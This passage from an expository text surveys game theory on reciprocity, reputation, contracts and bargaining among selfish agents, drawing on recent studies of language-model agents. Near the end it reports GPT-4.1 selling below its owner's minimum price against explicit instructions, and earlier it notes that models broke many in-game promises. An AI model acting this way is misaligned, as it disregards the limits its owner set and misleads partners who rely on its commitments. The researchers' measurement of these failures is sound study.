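With c = 1, b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 1.5, the discount factor must exceed 2/3. The agents do not need to recognise each other or remember what anyone did, because refusing to help makes the environment worse for the agent that refuses.

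This works less well in large groups. Geng and colleagues also study a public goods game for k agents in which one refusal degrades the environment with probability 1/k. Suppose the environment multiplies contributions by 3 in the good state and by 1.5 in the bad one, and γ = 0.9. Under their condition, universal help is then stable in groups of four but not of five. A driver on a busy road, or a search agent on the internet, has far less influence on the environment than a member of such a small group.

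### Individual and social utility

A designer can avoid the problem by having each agent take the society's gains into account directly. Hogg and Jennings (1997), in *Socially Rational Agents*, complained that autonomous agents had traditionally used "solipsistic" decision rules, under which each agent maximised only its individual utility. Mohamed and Huhns describe the alternative, in which an agent calculates every action's expected individual utility (the benefit to the agent minus its loss) and expected social utility (the same difference for the society). A selfish agent puts more emphasis on the first and a social agent on the second. Hogg and Jennings (2001), in *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, still aim for a decision rule that suits agents that are both individually rational and social.

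When a mattress in the road has three cars behind it, removing it has a utility of −5 for the agent and 15 for the other cars. An agent that gives these two utilities equal emphasis will stop and remove the mattress. Like the weight w, the emphasis determines what an agent should do once it cares about the society, but gives a selfish agent no reason to start caring.

Glass and Grosz describe "socially conscious" agents that accept some individually worse decisions because these make society better off, which is best for the agents themselves in the long term. This is true only if an agent's own share of the improvement is larger than what it gave up, or if other agents treat it better because of what it did.

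### Repayment in an endlessly repeated game

In the one-off helping game, nothing an agent did could affect how its partner treated it later. Suppose instead that A and B play the game repeatedly with no last round, and that B follows a strategy called grim trigger, which means B helps until A refuses and then never helps again.

If A always helps, it gets b − c in every round. The total, with later rounds discounted, is (b − c)/(1 − γ). If A refuses, it gets b once and then nothing. Helping is therefore at least as good for A when

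(b − c)/(1 − γ) ≥ b,

which simplifies to

γ ≥ c/b.

With c = 1 and b = 3, the discount factor γ must be at least 1/3 for a selfish agent to help. At γ = 0.5, helping is worth 4 and refusing is worth 3. At γ = 0.2, refusing is still worth 3 but helping is worth only 2.5, so a selfish agent refuses. The discount factor can represent either impatience or the chance of another round. In the second case, the agent should help a partner if the chance of meeting again is at least one in three.

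The threshold of 1/3 is the same as the weight w above which helping became rational in the one-off game. In both cases the agent gives up 1 for a benefit of 3, which it discounts either because the benefit goes to somebody else or because it comes later.

The condition makes mutual help possible but does not guarantee it. If each agent expects the other to refuse forever, an agent that helps once loses c without changing the other's behavior, so mutual refusal is also an equilibrium.

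The best-known strategy for repeated games is tit-for-tat, which helps in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous with simulations in which it did well against a wide variety of strategies. But Geng and colleagues find that two learning agents will not settle on it. An agent that faces tit-for-tat can always give up c in one round to gain b in the next, whatever happened before. If γ exceeds c/b, its best policy is therefore to help every time, even just after its partner has refused. Tit-for-tat would instead have it refuse at that point and lose its partner's help in the next round.

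Win-stay, lose-shift does better in this respect. An agent using it helps if both agents made the same choice in the last round, and refuses if they made different choices. After one agent refuses, both refuse for a round and then both go back to helping. The agent that refused first saves c and then loses b − c one round later, so refusing is unprofitable if γ > c/(b − c). With the usual numbers, this threshold is 1/2. The punishment is milder than under grim trigger, so the agents have to be more patient for it to deter refusal.

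### Sen's probabilistic reciprocity

Sen, in *Reciprocity* (1996), argued that games of this kind leave out too much. In most real exchanges, one party bears the burden and the other benefits, and favours differ in size. Suppose A spends five minutes picking up B's photographs and then asks B for a two-hour lift to the airport. Under tit-for-tat, B should agree because A helped last time. B should also keep agreeing if A asks for more lifts before B needs anything. The first move matters too, since two tit-for-tat agents that start by refusing will refuse forever.

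In Sen's alternative, each agent keeps a balance with every other agent. The balance is everything the other's help has saved it, minus everything it has spent on helping the other. When the other agent asks for a favour, it agrees with probability

1 / (1 + exp((extra cost − β × average cost − balance) / τ)).

The extra cost is what the favour would add to the agent's own work, and the average cost is what its tasks usually cost. The constant β sets how generous the agent is to agents it has no history with, and τ sets how sharply the probability changes. If the balance is zero and the extra cost is β times the average, the agent agrees half the time. It is more likely to agree if the extra cost is lower or its balance with the agent asking is larger.

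Sen used β = 0.5 and τ = 0.75. For an agent whose tasks cost 4 on average, these values give the following probabilities of helping:

| Extra cost of the favour | Balance −3 | Balance 0 | Balance +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 79% | over 99% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 6% | 79% |

Cooperation starts by chance. If every agent helped only those that had already helped it, none would help first. Under Sen's rule, an agent will probably do a stranger a favour that takes little effort. The stranger then has a positive balance and is more likely to help in return.

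The rule also limits what an agent can lose to a partner that never returns favours. If the agent gives up 1 unit for each favour, it has a 79% chance of agreeing to the first. The chance falls to 50% after one unreturned favour, 21% after two and 6% after three.

In Sen's experiment, agents ask for help only when it saves them more than the helper gives up. Two agents that trade favours can therefore both build up positive balances, and each becomes more willing to help the other. Sen states that one agent's balance is always the negative of the other's, but this would be true only if every favour saved exactly what the helper gave up.

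### The package-delivery experiment

Sen tested the rule on agents that deliver packages from a central depot along four straight routes, to places up to 3 units away. An agent can ask another agent leaving on the same route to take its package. Delivering a package alone takes effort equal to twice the distance. A helper uses 1 extra unit of effort for each unit of distance it carries both packages, plus twice any distance it travels beyond its own destination.

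There were four types of agent:

| Type | Asks for help | Gives help |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic | Yes | Always |
| Selfish | Yes | Never |
| Reciprocative | Yes | According to the probability rule |
| Individual | No | Never |

In groups containing only one type of agent, philanthropic agents had about a third less work than individual agents. Reciprocative agents did almost as well as philanthropic ones because they had built up enough credit with each other to accept nearly every request.

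Sen then mixed selfish agents into groups of reciprocative ones. When each of the 100 agents had 500 packages to deliver, the selfish agents did better than individual agents but worse than the reciprocative ones. When Sen made a quarter of the agents selfish and gave everyone only a few packages, the selfish agents did better than the reciprocative ones. A selfish agent can get a few favours from each reciprocative agent before that agent stops helping, and the reciprocative agents do not warn each other. But these gains are limited, whereas the gains reciprocative agents get from each other keep growing with the number of deliveries.

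Sen expected selfish agents to do well among philanthropic ones. None of the experiments tested this, but it follows from the fact that a philanthropic agent never stops accepting requests, so a selfish agent can have all the help it wants without giving any. A selfish agent thus has a reason to help only those partners that would otherwise stop helping it. Mohamed and Huhns report a similar finding by Cesta, Miceli and Rizzo, who simulated helpful agents alongside exploiters and found that the lack of any filter against exploiters endangered the society more than their presence did.

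Sen's conclusion that reciprocating is in the best interest of all agents is broader than the experiments support, because at least half of the agents in every mixed group were willing to reciprocate. A lone reciprocator among selfish agents would do a few favours for each of them and get nothing back.

Sen also compared the rule with tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat agents had average costs less than 5% lower, but divided the work much less evenly. They kept helping partners that already owed them a lot, so some agents did much of the work for others. An owner who cares only about their own agent's payoff might reasonably accept a slightly higher average cost to avoid the risk of their agent being one of those that do the extra work.

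Reciprocators can also take advantage of each other. In *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) simulates agents whose preferences depend on how altruistic their partners seem, and finds that reciprocal altruists can exploit less altruistic agents. This might happen if each agent helps only partners at least as altruistic as itself. When two unequal agents meet, the less altruistic one helps and the more altruistic one refuses, so a very altruistic agent can refuse most of the others and still receive their help.

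### Where repayment fails

The prospect of repayment gives an agent a reason to help only while it has future help to lose. If both agents know which round is the last, neither has a reason to help in it. Their choices in the second-to-last round then cannot affect the last, so they refuse in that round too, and the same reasoning carries back to the first. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that refusing in every round is the only equilibrium in which each choice is rational when the agent makes it, even if everyone can see everything that happens. Sen's reciprocative agents also had a fixed number of packages to deliver, but they cooperated because their rule depends only on the past. An agent that knew when the deliveries would end could have gained by refusing all requests near the end while still asking for help.

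Mistakes can do as much damage. Suppose two tit-for-tat agents are helping each other and A accidentally fails to help once. B refuses in the next round, A refuses in the one after, and they keep taking turns refusing. With c = 1 and b = 3, each then alternates between 3 and −1, averaging 1 instead of 2. Two grim trigger agents would never help each other again. Win-stay, lose-shift agents recover after a single round of mutual refusal. Geng and colleagues found that learning agents reliably arrived at win-stay, lose-shift, while grim trigger could become unstable when the agents sometimes acted at random.

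A third difficulty is that favours vary in cost. At γ = 0.9, with the usual costs and benefits, the future of a cooperative relationship is worth 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 18. A selfish agent should therefore refuse a favour that costs 20, even if refusing ends the relationship. It should also refuse to help a partner too weak to offer anything in return. Sen points out that agents also have to agree roughly on what each favour was worth, or each may believe that the other is in debt.

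Strangers have the least reason to help each other. If two agents will never meet again and nobody else learns what they did, refusing to help has no effect on anyone's later behaviour. Zhu and colleagues prove that selfish agents in this situation always refuse, however much they value future benefits.

### Agents that learn to reciprocate

Sen wrote the rule that the agents followed. Later researchers have studied whether agents can learn to reciprocate. Ordinary reinforcement learners treat other agents as a fixed part of the environment and usually end up refusing to help each other.

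*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) introduces learners called Reciprocators, which also keep a balance. After every move, a Reciprocator estimates how much the other agent's action raised or lowered the Reciprocator's expected return, compared with the other agent's usual behavior. It adds this to the balance and subtracts its own influence on the other agent. It then receives an extra reward equal to the existing balance multiplied by its latest influence, so it gets more reward for benefiting the other agent when the balance is positive and for harming it when the balance is negative. In effect, the Reciprocator has a weight w that rises and falls with how the other agent has treated it.

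In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which all payoffs were penalties, two ordinary learners ended with −1.98 each, close to what they would have got if both had always refused to cooperate. When an ordinary learner faced a Reciprocator, it got −1.06 and the Reciprocator got −1.03. The ordinary learner had no concern for its partner, but it learned that it did better by cooperating. An opponent that had practised on many earlier training runs took slight advantage of the Reciprocator, getting −0.98 while the Reciprocator got −1.06.

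Zhou and colleagues also observed a weakness in longer trials. Once the ordinary learner's actions matched what the Reciprocator expected, the learner's measured influence fell toward zero. The extra reward faded, and the Reciprocator began to exploit the learner. The learner then cooperated less, the extra reward returned, and the cycle started again.

These results suggest that an owner could gain by giving a learning agent an extra reward for reciprocity. They do not show that a selfish learner would come to reciprocate without that reward. Geng and colleagues provide better evidence of this, since their learners maximise only their own discounted payoffs. In their simulations, agents that started from mutual refusal learned win-stay, lose-shift. Random variation in the agents' experiences was enough to move them out of mutual refusal, and this happened more easily when each update was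 based on a smaller sample of interactions.

However, cooperation among learners doesn't always mean that cooperating benefits them. Geng and colleagues show that even in the one-off game, where refusing is always better, learners with optimistic starting expectations can settle into helping most of the time because they explore too little to discover that refusing would earn them more. With c/b = 1/3, this can happen if they choose at random in fewer than about 42% of their moves.

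### Reputation

An agent can have a reason to help a stranger if the agent's future partners will hear about it. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. Suppose agents take turns giving and receiving, always with new partners, and everyone can see who has refused. A helper gives up c now and receives b from another agent in the next round, so the condition is again γ ≥ c/b.

If agents only sometimes know each other's reputations, the benefit of helping must be larger relative to its cost for helping to be stable. Geng and colleagues consider a population in which an agent learns its partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes that it is good. Helping is then stable if γ × q > c/b. With γ = 0.9 and c/b = 1/3, agents need to recognise a bad partner more than 37% of the time.

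A reputation system also needs a rule for judging each act. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, describe four common rules, which assign the following reputations:

| Rule | Helps a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a good agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
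| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Image scoring is the simplest reputation rule, but it gives a bad reputation to any agent that refuses to help a cheat. A selfish agent would then help the cheat to protect its own reputation, so cheats would go unpunished. Simple standing and stern judging avoid this by treating the refusal as justified. Geng and colleagues examined eight such rules and found that all can sustain help if γ > c/b and agents nearly always know each other's reputations.

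The rule for judging acts also affects who benefits. Smit and Santos divided a population into a majority and a minority group and considered rules under which acts within a group could be judged differently from acts between groups. If the majority refused to help, the minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members, but the majority could still cooperate internally if the minority refused. Under some rules, help was widespread but favoured one group. Learning agents could reach fair cooperation, but under fewer rules than the equilibrium analysis had suggested, and when the benefit of help was low, some agents had to be cooperative from the start.

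### Gossip among language models

Systems whose agents have different owners rarely keep a public record of every act, so Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents rely on gossip. In each round, one agent (the donor) decided whether to help another that it would never meet again. The recipient then broadcast a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and all the donor's later partners could read it. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise only its own discounted payoff, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and told it the game would go on indefinitely. They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, which are well behind the strongest now available.

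| Model | Rounds with help, no gossip | Rounds with help, gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

The first four are chat models, and Zhu and colleagues class the others as reasoning models. The reasoning models never helped when nobody would hear about it. With gossip, they helped in most rounds, unless the game had a known last round or the researchers set the discount factor low. Some chat models helped even where they could not benefit from it. The reasoning models thus behaved much as the theory predicts for selfish agents. However, each agent made only four decisions as a donor, so this is a weak test of long-run behaviour.

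*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) adds that these agents had already acquired the social reasoning they needed in pretraining. The experiment therefore shows what gossip can do for a competent reasoner, but not whether an agent without that background could discover reputation-based cooperation from its payoffs alone. Geng and colleagues found that agents learned to help reputable partners, but in their image-scoring simulation, refusing disreputable partners was a preset rule.

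Zhu and colleagues also prove that gossip can support helping when γ ≥ c/b, but the strategy in their proof has the same flaw as image scoring. Each donor refuses any agent reported for refusing, and the refused agent then reports the donor. A donor with a clean record would therefore lose future help by refusing, so if γ exceeds c/b it would rather help. Simple standing fixes this because refusing a bad agent does not count against the donor. Helping good agents is then an equilibrium when γ ≥ c/b.

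Another weakness of the proof is that recipients have no incentive either to be honest or to lie, because their reports affect how others treat the donor but not their own payoffs. To test what happens when some agents lie, Zhu and colleagues added two colluding agents that never helped, praised each other and made false accusations against everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still ended up better off than the colluders, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and gradually stopped helping the colluders. Cooperation fell sharply when the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or 0 without saying which was good.

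In laboratory Prisoner's Dilemma games, people kept cooperating even when some of them could fake their reputations, but the dishonest players profited by deceiving the honest ones. *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment* describes simulations calibrated to those experiments, in which the same pattern holds in much larger populations and over longer periods.

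## Bargaining with rivals

A selfish agent that expects no favours in return can still sell its help. For the business agent, payment may be the only reason to help a competitor. Help sold for immediate payment is not benevolent in the sense used here, but the competitor still gets the help. Individuals face the same question as firms, because personal AI agents now buy things for their owners. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, point out that a person who gives an agent their bank details would not want it to donate their money to charity, or to accept a bad deal because the other side asked nicely.

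### Binding deals

Rosenschein and Genesereth dropped the assumption that agents are benevolent and replaced it with a procedure for making deals. Each agent submits a list of the outcomes it would accept, along with the move it will make if there is no deal. The agents must carry out an outcome that appears on every list, and a fair arbiter picks one if there are several.

In the one-off helping game with c = 1 and b = 3, suppose each agent lists the outcomes it would accept as a deal. A lists the outcome in which only B helps, which gives A 3, and the one in which both help, which gives A 2. A won't list the outcome in which only A helps, because it does better by refusing without a deal. It can also leave out the outcome in which neither helps, since both agents prefer mutual help. B reasons in the same way, so mutual help is the only outcome on both lists. The dilemma disappears because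 neither agent can take the other's help and then refuse to give its own. Rosenschein and Genesereth prove this for agents that know each other to be rational and treat each other's offers as already fixed.

Two agents that would both benefit from a deal may still fail to reach one. Rosenschein and Genesereth note that in the game of Chicken, an agent that expects its opponent to accept a poor outcome will list only its own favourite. If both agents do this, their lists have nothing in common. This tactic cannot work in the helping game, because an agent is better off with no deal than helping alone.

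### How the agents' goals fit together

In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein classify encounters between two agents by whether both can achieve their goals, and at what cost. They treat a goal as a set of world states, any of which would satisfy the agent. An agent's utility from a deal is the cost of achieving its goal alone minus the expected cost of its part in the joint plan.

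In a cooperative encounter, some joint plan satisfies both agents and leaves neither worse off than it would be alone. For example, a husband wants to do carpentry in the garage, where the car is parked, and his wife wants to drive to a baseball game. When she drives to the game, she also clears the garage for him.

In a compromise encounter, both agents can achieve their goals, but each must put in more effort than it would alone. Suppose the same couple both need the car on a workday. He can drive her to her office and then go on to his own, but this takes him longer than driving straight to work. If he compared every deal with having the car to himself, he would reject them all. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore compare each deal with what the goal is worth to him, so he will accept the detour if getting to work is worth more to him than the time the whole drive takes.

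In a conflict encounter, such as two bidders competing for one contract, no state of the world satisfies both agents. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show that such agents may still cooperate up to a point. The business agent and its competitor might split the cost of a site survey that both bids require, then compete as before.

Agents can also settle an unequal division of labour without money. Suppose one plan has a role that takes 6 units of work and a role that takes 3, while another plan has two roles that take 5 each. If the agents choose the first plan and toss a coin for the roles, each expects to do 4.5 units of work instead of 5. The coin toss works under Zlotkin and Rosenschein's assumptions that agents care only about expected utility and always keep their public commitments. If agents could break their commitments, the one that lost the toss would walk away.

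### Dividing the gains

Two agents who both want a deal may prefer different terms. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a seller who could sell a bag of rice elsewhere for $1 and a buyer who could buy one elsewhere for $2. Both do better by trading with each other at any price in between. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two agents' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each would get if they failed to agree. In this example, the solution is a price of $1.50.

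Nash derived this rule from four requirements. No other deal should make one agent better off without making the other worse off. Agents in identical positions should get the same. Measuring an agent's utility in different units should not change which deal is chosen, and neither should removing deals the agents would not have chosen.

Suppose two selfish agents can divide 10 units if they agree and get nothing if they don't. If A gets x, the product of their gains is x(10 − x), which is largest when each gets 5. If A could get 4 elsewhere, only the remaining 6 would be a gain from agreement, and they would split it equally, so A would end up with 7. A good alternative therefore gets an agent a larger share even if the agent never uses it.

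Caring about the other agent has the opposite effect. If A gives B's payoff a weight of w = 1/4, A's utility is x + (10 − x)/4, or 2.5 + 0.75x. The product to maximise is now

(2.5 + 0.75x)(10 − x),

which is largest at x = 3.33. At an equal split, A's utility would be 6.25. Giving B one more unit would cost A only 0.75, or 12% of its gain, while B's gain would rise by 20%, so the solution moves in B's favour. In general, if A has weight w and B is selfish, A gets 5(1 − 2w)/(1 − w), as long as w is no more than 1/2:

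| Weight A gives to B's payoff | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| −1/4 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/4 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 10 |

At w = 1/2, A gives up everything, although it still values its own payoff twice as much as B's. A spiteful agent does better than a selfish one because it prefers no deal to some deals that a selfish agent would accept. If both agents have w = 1/4, the effects cancel and each gets 5 again. Concern for others lowers an agent's payoff in bargaining only when the other side has less of it, which matters to an owner deciding what weight to give an agent.

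The calculation also assumes that each agent knows the other's utility. An agent with w = 1/4 still prefers a unit for itself to a unit for B, so it has a reason to hide its concern for B and bargain as if it were selfish.

### What to charge a rival for help

Competitors often lose something when the other gains. A firm that saves money on a project can cut its prices and take customers from its rival. Suppose each agent loses s for every unit the other gains, and gains s for every unit the other loses. A can help B at a cost of c for a benefit of b, and B pays a price p. Before counting the rivalry, A gains p − c and B gains b − p. Selling the help benefits A if

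(p − c) − s(b − p) > 0,

and buying it benefits B if

(b − p) − s(p − c) > 0.

Solving each for p, the price must lie between (c + sb)/(1 + s) and (b + sc)/(1 + s). For help that costs 2 and is worth 6, this gives:

| s | Lowest price A will accept | Highest price B will pay | Each agent's gain at a price of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 3.33 | 4.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

As the rivalry gets stronger, A needs more compensation for helping a competitor, and B is less willing to pay because its money strengthens A. At s = 1 the agents can trade only at a price of 4, where neither gains, and when s is higher no price is acceptable to both.

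Rivalry need not be equal on both sides. A small shop may lose a lot when a supermarket saves money, while the shop's profits barely affect the supermarket. If A loses 1 for every unit B gains, but B loses nothing when A gains, A can still sell help that costs it 2 and gives B 6, at a price between 4 and 6. More generally, when the benefit to B, b, is greater than the cost to A, c, some price benefits both as long as the product of their rates of loss (how much each loses per unit the other gains) is less than 1.

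Paid help to a rival is therefore rational for a selfish agent when the help is worth more to the rival than it costs the helper, the rivalry is not total, and the price covers both the cost and the harm from a stronger rival. Unpaid help is not rational, because it leaves the helper worse off by c + sb, which is 5 when s = 1/2. Even if the help took no effort, as when a firm passes on information it already has, the helper would lose 3.

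Later repayment could still make it rational to help a rival, and so could strong concern for the rival. At s = 1/2, an agent would have to value the rival's payoff more than 5/7 as much as its own to help without repayment, compared with 1/3 if they were not rivals. At s = 1, it would have to value the rival's payoff more than its own.

The contract may be worth more to one bidder than to the other. A competitor with idle machinery might be able to do the work for much less, making the contract worth 6 to the competitor and 2 to the business agent. The business agent could then win the contract and pass the work on to the competitor for a price. One bidder could also pay the other to stay out of the auction, which might benefit both at the customer's expense.

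### Why good deals fail

So far, each agent has known what the help costs and what it is worth. Suppose instead that A can help at a cost of 2 but doesn't know whether the help is worth 6 or 3 to B, and considers the two equally likely. If A asks for just under 3, B will always accept and A will gain about 1. If A asks for just under 6, B will accept half the time, so A will gain about 2 on average. A selfish agent will ask for the higher price, and half the time it will lose a deal that would have benefited both. A can't solve this by asking B what the help is worth, because B would say 3 in either case.

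A better procedure cannot always solve the problem. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides have private information, no procedure can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade if it must also give agents no reason to lie, leave nobody worse off for taking part and run without outside money (cited in Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*).

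Zlotkin and Rosenschein found a similar trade-off when agents declare the worth of their goals before negotiating. At a junction, for example, two drivers may know from their lanes where each wants to go, but not how urgently. Strict handling of these declarations was more stable, meaning agents had less reason to deviate from the recommended strategy, but tolerant handling was more efficient.

Even when nothing is hidden, a deal can fail because the parties can't reliably commit to keeping their promises. Suppose A must help first, at a cost of 2, and B has promised to pay 4 afterwards. Once B has received the help, it does better by keeping the money. A can foresee this and will refuse to help, so both lose a gain of 2. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Wyse and colleagues argue that it may be especially serious for AI agents, because people can start and stop them at will, and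 they may not last long enough to build a reputation.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) discusses hidden information and weak commitment as explanations for why rational states go to war instead of settling. Clifton is less convinced by the explanation that the sides can't divide what they are fighting over, because they could hold a lottery for it, weighted by each side's chance of winning the war.

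A contract solves the hold-up problem if it makes B lose more by breaking the promise than the 4 it would save. But A may still not know what the help is worth to B, so the agents may fail to agree on a price. An agent that can bind itself to pay for help can also bind itself to an unreasonable demand. Clifton illustrates the danger of binding commitments with the game of Chicken, in which each driver wants to be the first to throw away the steering wheel, since the other must then swerve. If both do it, they crash.

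### Contracts between language models

Wyse and colleagues built CT-Bench to test whether language models can use contracts. In this game, two players cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares, and entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips for the start and the goal. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, while a player that fails scores nothing. Each player aims to maximise its own score.

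In the main version, the players promise to pay for each other's future moves but can break these promises. The 80 boards differ in how much the players need each other. On 20 boards each player can finish alone, on 20 neither can, and on 40 only the red player can. Wyse and colleagues tested six models, each playing against a copy of itself.

Without contracts, both players finished in 60% of games. Players failed to keep 32% of their promises on average, from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. In some of these cases, they may have lacked the chips rather than acted in bad faith.

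The players could then negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, a separate language model turned their agreement into a list of squares and who would pay for each, and the game enforced it automatically. A player without the chips it owed scored zero. The average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79% of the time, compared with 61% without a contract.

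Contracts left in ordinary language made things worse on these boards, and both players finished only 46% of the time. Both kinds of contract covered roughly 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed four chips from each other in total, so they had to make further arrangements during play. They made only half as many of these arrangements with ordinary-language contracts as with the other kind, often because they believed the contract already covered what they needed.

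On boards where only the red player could finish alone, the enforced contracts raised the blue player's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the red player's. Bargaining theory predicts that both players would gain. Red can score 70 alone and blue 0, while together they can score 140. If they could transfer points freely, the Nash bargaining solution would give red 105 and blue 35. Instead, about half of the contracts had each player pay for the same number of squares. An equal exchange leaves red no better off than before, so red received none of the gain its help made possible.

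The models could ask for more when the contract was about points, which let a player promise the other up to 20 of its points for reaching the goal. On 39% of the boards where red had the advantage, only one player received any points. Red players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average. Wyse and colleagues suggest that a contract about squares is harder to exploit because the agent has to work out a new route at the same time. Their results come from older models, most of which played each board only once per type of contract.

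### Disagreement about what is fair

Two agents may agree to divide the gains from cooperation fairly but disagree about what is fair. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests how to deal with this in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his example, two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma for four rounds. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. They can read each other's code, so they can rely on an agreement. If both cooperate in every round, each gets a total of 12, and if neither ever cooperates, each gets 8.

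Suppose B insists on defecting in one round while A cooperates in all four. A would get 9 and B would get 14. A would do better than the 8 it would get if both defected in every round, but Yudkowsky argues that A should refuse, because if A were willing to accept, every agent that could read its code would make the same demand.

But B might sincerely believe that 11 for A and 13 for B is fair. Yudkowsky proposes that A accept a bargain it considers unfair only if B also gets less than it would from the bargain A considers fair. A could therefore accept 10 for itself and 11 for B. B gets less than the 12 it would have got by agreeing with A, so it gains nothing by exaggerating its idea of fairness. Both still do better than 8. In practice, each agent would list increasingly unfair bargains, each giving the other agent a little less than the one before, and look for one that both can accept.

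An agent can apply the same principle to a single offer by accepting it with some probability less than 1. Suppose a rival offers 4 of the 10 units to A and wants to keep 6. If A accepts with 80% probability, the rival can expect 4.8, slightly less than the 5 it would get from an equal split. A can expect 3.2, more than the zero it would get by always refusing.

However, once the rival has made its offer, A would do better to accept the certain 4. Taken alone, the refusal is irrational for a selfish agent. It makes sense only as part of a disposition that rivals can detect before they make an offer, from the agent's code or its reputation.

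In the comments on Yudkowsky's proposal, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each agent gets what the other considers its fair share. In the example, A would get 11 and B would get 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. Another commenter objected that an agent could then make greedy claims without losing anything. If B claimed that 9 for A and 14 for B was fair, A's payoff would fall to 9 while B still got 12. A merely selfish B would have no reason either to do this or to avoid it, but a slightly spiteful B would do it. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an agent that exaggerates gets less, but some value is destroyed when two agents honestly disagree.

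Neither rule determines what is fair. Utilities have no common scale, so "12 each" need not mean that the agents benefit equally. Yudkowsky assumes that each agent already has a fair division in mind. The rule also fails if the other agent can easily go elsewhere. A seller might penalise an unfair offer by selling only half as many paperclips at the lower price, but the buyer could get the other half from another seller on the same terms. One commenter asked how the rule would work with more than two agents, since some might then get more than their fair share at the expense of others.

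### Conceding too much

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared how people and language models make concessions. They had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player knew what the chips were worth to them but not what most colours were worth to the others. Players made three proposals each per game and earned real money from their gains. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built program that estimated the other players' valuations from their responses.

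In games with three colours, GPT-4o groups achieved 62% of the largest possible total gain and human groups 59%. Gemini did worse than both, while the purpose-built program achieved 74–80%, depending on the number of colours. Despite the similar totals, people and GPT-4o traded differently. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, while the language models sometimes offered five chips for one and more often proposed trades that would have left them worse off.

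These results do not show how much an agent loses by conceding, because every group contained only one kind of player. When one GPT-4o agent gave away too much, another GPT-4o agent received it. Both language models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to current models.

Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations between models over goods such as those on Craigslist and Amazon. Each of five models from 2025 or earlier played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each agent had a private limit on the price it could accept, and each pair had up to ten rounds to agree. In a third of the negotiations, no price was acceptable to both agents.

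When a worthwhile deal existed, the buyer that conceded fastest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worst. It gave up an average of 67% of its remaining gain per round, made a deal 86.4% of the time, and got 24.3% of the available gain when it did. The most successful buyer, OpenAI's o3, conceded 47% per round, but made a deal more often (98.0% of the time) and got more of the gain (47.2%).

A seller can concede quickly and still do well. When selling, o3 conceded faster than any other model, but it opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It got 77.0% of the gain and reached a deal 95.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded least as a seller and had the lowest deal rate of the five, at 91.7%. With only five models, Bergemann and colleagues can show that these habits are correlated with results, but not that they cause them. Their prompts also recommended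 tactics such as aggressive opening offers.

When o3 was the buyer and no worthwhile deal was possible, GPT-4.1, as the seller, sold below its own minimum price in 11.5% of negotiations, despite explicit instructions not to. Such a sale benefits the buyer at the expense of the seller's owner, but it is a failure to follow the owner's goals, not evidence of concern for the buyer.

How well a bargaining style works also depends on the opponent. o3 got 88.4% of the gain when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash but 67.7% when selling to a copy of itself. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues study models that negotiate how to divide a set of items. To account for the opponent's effect, they treat each model as a strategy in a larger game and look for that game's equilibria.

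### Honesty and credulity

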